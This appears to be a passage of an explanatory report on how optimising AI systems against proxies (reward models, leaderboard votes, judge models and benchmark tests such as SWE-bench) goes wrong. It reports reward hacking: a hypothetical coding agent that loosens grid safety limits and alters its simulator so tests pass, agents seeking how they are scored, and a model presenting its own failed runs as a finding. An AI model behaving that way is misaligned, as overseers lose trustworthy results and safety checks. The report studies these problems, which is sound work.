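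Majka and El-Mhamdi call the normal case benign, but they assume that quality varies more than the discrepancy (a > b). That assumption excludes this example, because the covariance c cannot exceed √(ab) in size. When a > b, √(ab) is less than a, so a + c must be positive.

A proxy like this one is at least easy to detect, because a modest sample of trusted judgements would probably reveal its overall correlation of −0.35 with quality. With normal distributions, the slope of expected quality against score also has the same sign at every score, so expected quality cannot rise and then fall as scores increase.

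Heavy tails can make the danger much harder to detect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy between proxy and quality averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of quality, so the two correlate highly overall. Yet the average quality of the selected candidates falls without limit as selection becomes more extreme, because the discrepancy has the heaviest tails among the worst candidates. Scientific fraud might follow this pattern if most fraudulent papers got modest scores but a few scored higher than any honest paper could.

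### Overoptimisation in reward models

AI developers select for high scores much more strongly than employers do, because they can generate thousands of answers to choose from or train a model on millions of scores. They often get the scores from a reward model, an AI model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which ones people will prefer. Overoptimisation means selecting so strongly for high scores on such a proxy that quality stops improving or gets worse.

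In the classic experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as true quality, because collecting enough human judgements was too expensive. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those choices. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and scored its answers with the gold model.

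They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and they keep the one the proxy scores highest, as in the arithmetic above. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method moved from the starting model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the old one to give a particular answer, averaged over the new model's answers. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for the best of 10 and 3.6 for the best of 100.

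If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α represents the initial gain and β the later loss, and each method has its own values. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gold score of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

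Independent normal noise could not have caused the fall, because with such noise the top scorer of 100 is still better on average than the top scorer of 10. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and optimisation then produces answers longer than any it was trained on.

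The setup does not account for people sometimes preferring answers that only look good, which makes their choices a proxy for quality too. It also used language models too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not eliminate overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

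### Better reward models and more data

Larger reward models helped in the 2022 experiments, mainly by reducing β. More data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model changed little. A model with 6 billion parameters started at a higher gold score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

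Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the value of extra data more precisely. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used it to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score each proxy could reach rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This pattern held for all three proxy sizes and also held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

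This growth is so slow that, if the pattern continues, repeating the improvement made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (explaining 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%) and would mean that further gains need somewhat fewer comparisons. Growth in direct proportion to the number of comparisons fitted badly.

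Aouad and colleagues also derived a limit on how much anyone can gain. If K is the permitted KL divergence and N the number of comparisons, the gain is at most roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of K and log N)

Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow in step with log N, since a smaller K wastes information in the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Their theory explains why gains run out but not why quality falls afterwards, because it shows that an ideal proxy would stop helping rather than do harm. Their experiments also used a gold model in place of people, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

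### Ensembles

Another remedy is to average the scores of several reward models or judge models, in the hope that an answer which fools one will not fool the rest. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much this depends on the judges making different mistakes. If J judges each have an error variance of σ², and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

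variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges' scores reduces the error variance only to 60% of a single judge's. Adding more judges can't reduce it below 50%, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

Disagreement between the judges is a poor warning sign, because it reveals only the errors they don't share. If every judge gives high scores to confident but false claims, they will agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone, so finding it requires outside evidence of quality.

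They also put an upper limit on how much the average score can overstate the quality of the best-scoring of K answers. The expected overstatement is at most √(2v log K), where v is the variance above, if we leave aside any constant bias and assume that extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. For the best of 100 answers, this limit is 3.0 standard deviations of one judge's error with a single judge and 2.4 with five, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 2.1.

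This agrees with the earlier experiments that Afrin and Shihab review. Ensembles often reduced overoptimisation, especially when their members differed before training on preference data, but they did not remove mistakes that all the members shared.

### Staying close to the starting model

Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, training then maximises

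reward − β × KL divergence

where β now means the strength of the penalty. The starting model writes the kinds of answer that the reward model learned to judge, so staying close to it should keep the reward model's scores meaningful.

In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The language model ended up closer to where it began, but its gold score at any given distance from that starting point did not improve. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. According to *PIRA* (2025), such constraints limit reward hacking but often leave some of the model's potential unused.

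Later work suggests that developers can do better by updating the reference model from which they measure drift. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically replacing the reference model with the current one worked better than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time. The proposed explanation is that each reset keeps the model near the good region it has just found.

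A drift penalty offers little protection if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that a model can then get an arbitrarily high average reward with little drift and low true quality. For example, a bug might give a score of 100,000 to a worthless answer that the starting model produces once in a million attempts. If training raises that rate to once in a thousand, the average score rises by about 100. The KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.006, less than a two-hundredth of the figure for the best of 10, and the other 999 answers in every thousand are no better than before.

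Developers who want to stop training early cannot tell from the proxy score when to do so, because it usually keeps rising after quality has peaked. The peak may also come early. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), existing methods that train directly on preferences performed best after seeing only 30–40% of the data. The paper's proposed method kept improving or held steady for longer and drifted less, which suggests that changing the training method can sometimes remove the need to stop so soon.

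### Limited and unlimited optimisation

Some optimisation helps, but too much hurts, and the harm could be severe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable AI system would cause a disaster by pursuing almost any fixed goal about outcomes. In its hypothetical example, an AI coding agent manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

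Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the outcomes of two baseline systems. The first system acts at random and achieves nothing, but does little harm because serious harm takes skill. The second is highly capable and pursues an arbitrary goal, so it may rearrange the world in ways that leave almost nothing people value.

They prove that avoiding catastrophe under full optimisation requires a minimum amount of information about what people want:

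information needed ≥ D / p

Here p is a capable system's highest chance of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. D depends on the safety threshold and on the value an arbitrary goal produces, and it grows as that value approaches zero.

A companion result, Goldilocks' Law, is that however little information the designers provide, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, does better than acting at random. Together, the two results mean that the same proxy can help under weak optimisation and fail under strong optimisation. But Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and level of optimisation exist. It gives no method for finding them, and the improvement may be too small to matter.

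The catastrophe result relies on assumptions that are easier to question than the proof:

- Learning the value of one outcome tells the system nothing about any other. In reality, knowing that people dislike blackouts rules out a vast number of futures at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes, but still assume that nothing carries over from one group to another.
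- Designers fix the goal before the system learns about its environment, and never correct it.
- The system knows its environment and finds the best possible way to maximise the goal. Today's models fall well short of that, and developers usually stop training them before release. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such models could still behave as if they were pursuing a fixed goal.

The size of the requirement is also uncertain. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one complete future for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that designers would need to list millions or billions of safe futures in case some proved unattainable. But D depends on how hard it is to identify a safe outcome, which may take far less information than describing one fully. If the safety threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields 0.001, and p is one in a million, the formula gives a requirement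 of about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Developers already train models on far more text than that, and much of it is about what people want. The requirement could be out of reach if safe outcomes are astronomically rare, as Marklund and colleagues seem to expect, but nobody has measured how rare they are.

Besides limiting optimisation, Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the goal as people see what the system does. Gao and colleagues had earlier estimated how much this might help in reinforcement learning. If developers cover a total distance d in k equal steps and train a new reward model on fresh preferences before each step, the final gold score rises by βd log k, where β is again the constant from the fitted curve. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from step to step, and it cannot hold for very large k because the curve is unreliable over very short distances.

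## Win rates between AI systems

Developers often compare two AI models by giving both the same request and asking someone which answer is better. Reward models learn from choices like these, and public leaderboards use them to rank finished models. The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023. Visitors type any request, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie.

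### Turning votes into a ranking

Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Mojon and colleagues applied to law firms. For two AI models, A and B, the formula is

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The leaderboard's software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Multiplying these scores by about 174 puts them on the same scale as Elo ratings in chess, where the formula becomes

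probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Unlike raw win rates, the ratings account for the strength of the opponents. A model that wins 70% of its votes against a rival rated 1,000 gets a rating of about 1,147, while one that wins only 55% against a rival rated 1,150 gets about 1,185.

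This works only if a single number is enough to describe each model. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula predicts A will beat C 76% of the time. The real figure could be quite different if C is strong on the requests A handles worst.

A win rate also depends on what people ask. Suppose A wins 80% of the votes on coding but 40% of the votes on everyday questions. It wins 60% overall if half the requests are about coding, and 44% if a tenth are. Voters also may not want the same things as the people who will use the model at work.

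Developers can count ties in several ways. If a system has 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses, they could report a win rate of 40% (counting only wins), 55% (counting each tie as half a win), 57% (leaving ties out of the total) or 70% (counting ties as wins).

Win rates do not measure whether an answer was good enough to use. If two models invent their sources, one of them can still win. Ratings have the same limitation, because adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change any predicted win rate.

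### Private testing on a public leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied data on two million Chatbot Arena votes and 243 models. It found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4. In the same period it counted 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

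To measure the resulting winner's curse, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The gap between the identical copies is due entirely to chance, and it is small, since a 17-point lead means a win rate of only 52%. If the paper's margins of error are 95% intervals, each copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. That is enough to move a model up several places where scores are close, although new votes after release would gradually reduce the error.

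A company can gain more by testing versions that really differ, but part of that gain is genuine, because voters prefer the version it chooses. The size of the total gain is unclear. Singh and colleagues also simulated it, but they report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Companies can also train their models on the site's data. The study estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, which suggests it had mostly learned what the site's users ask for and like.

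The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A withdrawn model's rating depends on the opponents and requests it faced before it was withdrawn, so it may not be comparable with a newer model's rating.

The paper discloses that many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The researchers recommended that the site publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test privately at once, for example to three.

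Chatbot Arena's organisers disputed parts of the study. They said it was not unfair that some companies chose to submit more versions, and that publishing scores for models the public could not use made no sense. The second point is a fair reason to keep unreleased models anonymous, but the site could still reveal how many versions a company had tested.

### What voters and judge models reward besides substance

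In 2024 Chatbot Arena's organisers found that voters favoured longer answers, and that length mattered much more than headings, lists or bold text. The site now adjusts its default ranking for style. Users also tend to like agreeable answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered people too much, though the users who tried it in tests had seemed to like it.

Judge models can have even stronger preferences. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on pairs of answers with equal content. It always chose the more elaborate answer over the simpler one, and the formatted answer over the unformatted one. But it penalised obvious padding, so it seems to have favoured the appearance of substance rather than length itself.

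Many judges also favour an answer because of its position. By our calculation from Xu and colleagues' estimates, Claude Opus 4.8 would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time, and DeepSeek-chat about 8%. The figure for Opus comes from a single set of answers, so it is rough.

Signs of evidence can also sway newer judges. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) added source labels and similar features to one of two answers without changing its substance. The right verdict was a tie, but in one set of 200 pairs GPT-5.5 chose the answer with the labels 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length did not explain the effect.

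Telling a judge to ignore citations can make it worse at recognising real differences. Zhao and colleagues also built 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but a step in the evidence was missing or weaker in the answer with citations. Two human annotators agreed that the plain answer was better in 91 of them. With stricter instructions, the judges stopped favouring the citations but began to call some of these pairs ties. They still chose a correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time, so a test with only obvious errors would not have revealed the problem. The judges did better when they first stripped the citation display from both answers and then compared what was left, though this added a second step.

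### Why votes cannot separate quality from a taste for length

A natural way to correct for length is to add it to the Bradley–Terry model, estimate how much the judge likes it, and subtract that amount. With a term for position as well, the formula is

probability that the first answer wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(q1 − q2 + c(x1 − x2) + k))

Here q1 and q2 are the qualities of the two answers, and x is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. c is the judge's preference for long answers, and k is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot determine c.

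Win rates alone cannot separate the quality of an answer from a judge's preference for length. Suppose a short answer has a quality of 1, a long one has a quality of 0, and the judge gives a bonus of 1 for length. If we ignore position, each answer wins half the time. Each would also win half the time if both had a quality of 1 and the judge gave no bonus for length, even though the short answer would no longer be better.

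If we lower the length bonus and raise the estimated quality of every long answer by the same amount, every prediction stays the same. Collecting more votes or adding more answers doesn't separate the bonus from quality, since each new answer has its own unknown quality. Evaluators can test for position effects, however, by showing the same two answers in both orders and seeing whether the verdict changes.

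Xu and colleagues showed this with 48 pools of answers and real verdicts from four judges. They changed the length bonus, re-estimated the qualities, and measured how well the formula fitted the verdicts. The fit, or likelihood, stayed the same to four decimal places. The largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest but contained no more information about the bonus. This result follows from the algebra, so no data could have contradicted it.

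Software can calculate a length-corrected win rate by assuming that quality is unrelated to length. It then counts any tendency for longer answers to win as bias.

Chatbot Arena's adjustment for style has a slightly different problem. The same model writes longer answers to some requests than to others, so researchers can use the votes to check whether it wins more often when it writes more. If it does, they still can't tell from the votes whether voters like length or whether the longer answers are better.

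### When a correction for length helps

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on answers whose quality they knew. They built pools of 30 answers from true and false statements, and measured quality as the number of true statements minus false ones. They then added empty elaboration to some answers regardless of quality, so the correction's assumption was true by design. Each pool had five fully correct answers, and the table shows what share of these ended up in the top five.

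| Judge | Pools | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 64% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 93% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The correction helped the cheaper judges a lot, although only Llama and Qwen had enough pools for the gains to be statistically significant. The strongest judges showed little preference for elaboration and found all five answers without the correction. This is encouraging, but each of them was tested on only one to three pools. A judge that resists elaboration may also be biased by something else, as GPT-5.5 was by source labels. The strongest judges cost 10 to 100 times as much per comparison, so large evaluations often use the cheaper ones that need correcting.

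If longer answers are better, correcting for length removes real differences in quality. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

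One solution is to collect a few trusted judgements and apply the length correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the original ranking. These judgements can also help correct the pass rate that a judge model reports. With 10 trusted comparisons, the rule never applied the correction in 6,000 decisions where length was a real sign of quality. But those decisions came from only 60 pools, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The rule also often fails to apply the correction when it would help. Even with 40 trusted comparisons, it applied the correction in only 59% of cases where length was irrelevant to quality.

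The other solution is to show the judge the same content at two lengths. The quality terms cancel, so the votes directly measure the judge's preference for length. In the two-answer example, a judge with a length bonus of 1 would choose the longer version 73% of the time, and a judge with no bonus would choose it 50% of the time. Xu and colleagues tried this with four judges and found that the verdicts contained information about the bonus, and that more content gave more information.

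This method works only if the two versions say the same thing. That is easy to ensure when the extra words add no information, but much harder with a research report, where a longer version usually adds details that some readers need.

### Comparing AI models with professionals

A win rate can also compare an AI model with a person. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark of this kind, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as software developers, social workers and film editors. OpenAI chose occupations that are mostly digital and have the highest total pay in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and a task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

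For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI model's work with a professional's, spending over an hour on each comparison. The work was unlabelled, but graders might still have recognised a model by its style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other didn't. Graders choosing at random would agree about half the time, so a single expert's verdict is a noisy measure.

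OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the human figure. But the grader is based on GPT-5 and agreed less with experts when it assessed work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

The best model in the original study was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported much higher scores when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for the later GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 report in EconoTimes.

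These scores combine different strengths. In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work, mainly for formatting faults, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Some of those faults mattered, since over half of its PDFs had contained stray black squares. But a client who cares mostly about correct figures might rank the models differently. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a test, AA-Briefcase, that explicitly combines comparisons of task success, analysis and presentation into one Elo rating.

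#### What a 50% score means

A GDPval score of 50% means that graders preferred the professional's work half the time. The score counts every tie in the model's favour, so 50% is slightly below parity. If the model and the professional were equally good and a fifth of comparisons were ties, the model would score 60%.

A score of 50% also does not mean that AI can do half of someone's job, because the tasks are self-contained, come with full instructions and allow only one attempt. They leave out work that depends on talking to colleagues or on knowledge nobody has written down. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

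A win rate also counts every loss equally. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", for failures such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, they judged GPT-5's work to be better.

For an employer, the value of a given win rate depends on how long it takes to check the work. In the study, a task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's version took 109. Suppose the professional reviews the model's work and redoes the task whenever that work is worse than their own. If we ignore the few minutes the model needs, then

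expected time = 109 + (1 − win rate) × 404

At a win rate of 50%, this comes to 311 minutes, a saving of about a quarter. At 85%, the total is 170 minutes, nearly two-thirds of it spent checking. Below 27%, using the model takes longer than doing the task without it. The calculation leaves out the consequences of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

There is some evidence on whether GDPval scores predict what businesses find useful. OpenAI found that, across 19 types of department, use of its most advanced models tended to grow fastest where GPT-5.6 had improved most on GDPval. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34. With only 19 types of department, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Use is also only a proxy for usefulness, as Amazon's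 leaderboard of AI tokens showed.

Epoch AI, a research group, instead judges models' work by the standard it expects of its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Such a report might still win a side-by-side comparison with a worse one.

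*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that both newer models also fell short of the standard. But the tasks all came from a single organisation, and Epoch had already removed a chart-making task from the original test because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough. The models' failure on every remaining task therefore somewhat understates how useful they are.

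## Automated tests and benchmark scores as measures of useful work

An expert needed over an hour to compare two pieces of work for GDPval. In a benchmark built on automated tests, a computer can check a program in minutes and will usually get the same result the next time. However, a program can pass its tests and still be one that nobody wants to use.

### How SWE-bench scores a task

SWE-bench, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects in its full version (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). When someone reports a problem (an issue) in such a project, a contributor writes a set of code changes, called a patch, and submits it in a pull request. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the software. Contributors often add tests, short programs that check, for example, that a function now returns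 the right value.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark scores a model. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the human fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests on the patched code. Tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it check whether the patch solves the issue. Tests that passed both before and after check whether the patch breaks anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, and its score is the share of problems it solves.

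In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 that seemed fair, which became SWE-bench Verified. A harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Both benchmarks judge every patch using tests written to check one particular patch, which causes many of their faults.

### Tests that check too little

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a tool for building websites. The task was to add a new way of passing a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so the human patch first converts the password to text. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 AI-written patches that skipped the conversion still passed.

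Yu and colleagues used an AI model to write stronger tests. It first wrote tests for lines of code near the fix that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, or about 20%. The score of the top agent (an AI model with software that lets it run commands and edit files) fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Scores fell by a similar amount on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, so a harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests.

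Stronger tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests required details of the human patch in 53 of the 500 problems, and they corrected those tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) re-examined 60 Django patches that the corrected tests reject. They reclassified eight as correct, mostly because the failing test checked something the issue never specified, such as the wording of a message. In total, they considered 55 patches wrong, including three that had passed the stronger tests. For 32 of the 55, an AI model judged that the issue may not require what the failing test checks. If the same pattern held across the benchmark, the share of passing patches that clearly fail to do what the issue required would be nearer 7% than 20%. This estimate is rough because it comes from one project.

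*SecProbe* (2026), a study of security fixes, found a similar share. Of 100 patches that passed the tests, an expert judged 8 to be incomplete. Others may also have been incomplete, because the expert reviewed only patches to which an AI model had given two very different ratings.

### Tests that demand too much

Other faults make models look worse than they are. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

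In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular details of the code. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called "get_annotation". That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. For example, one human patch fixed three issues in a mathematics program, and the tests covered all three, but the model was given a description of only one.

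The 59.4% with unfair tests is a share only of the problems that a strong model often failed, where such tests should be most common. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%, so better programming could add only about three points.

### Solutions seen in training

Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue did not explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

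The projects in SWE-bench are public, so their code and its later fixes can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. For some problems, all three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the issue, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's ID alone. Remembering the fix helps most on problems with unfair tests, which a model can't pass through skill alone.

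METR reported in August 2026 that agents during a July evaluation had looked for information about how they were being scored.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it later withdrew that recommendation. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and the company decided to check the benchmark's tasks.

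An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for each of the 731 tasks and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents ran the tests, inspected the code and studied why models had failed, repeating this several times for each task. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before reading the automated analysis.

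The agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). From these counts, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The faults were overly strict tests, prompts that left out requirements, misleading prompts, and tests that checked too little. The two groups differed most on tests that checked too little, which the engineers found in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so some faults may remain undetected.

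Broken tasks can push a score up or down. Suppose a benchmark rejects every patch on a share s of its tasks, accepts every patch on a share w, and judges the rest correctly. A model that can really solve a share p of the tasks then scores

score = p × (1 − s − w) + w

The table uses s = 20% and w = 10%.

| Tasks the model can really solve | Score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 24% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 73% |

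The same broken tasks raise the weakest model's score and lower the strongest model's. The models still rank in the correct order, but the gap between these two shrinks from 70 points to 49.

Even a model that solved every sound task on SWE-Bench Pro would have to pass more than a quarter of the 200 broken ones to score 80.3%. It might pass them because the tests are weak, because it guesses an unstated detail, or because it remembers the fix. OpenAI now hopes experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for AI models, rather than adapt tests from old pull requests.

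### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

Even a perfect set of tests would show only that the software works. Maintainers also care whether others can read the code and build on it. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) measured how much this matters.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The patches addressed problems from a set of 95. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, though they may have guessed. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

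The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of these rejections were probably close calls. To allow for this, METR calculated

adjusted acceptance rate = share of the model's patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. Test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

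This assumes that maintainers would reject a good AI patch as often as they reject a human one. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 80%, so the 50% in the example could be anywhere from a little over 40% to a little over 60%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

After the adjustment, test scores averaged 24 points higher than acceptance rates (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points without it. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected by maintainers. This seems fair, since in a small check maintainers would have accepted a failing patch for only one of 27 problems. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

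Some of the rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the issue, failures the tests should have caught. The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

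Additional tests could catch some of these faults. *SWE-Gate* (2026) adds automated tests for requirements that maintainers had raised during code review, such as compatibility. Many patches that passed the ordinary tests failed the added ones.

Acceptance rates also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. The standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

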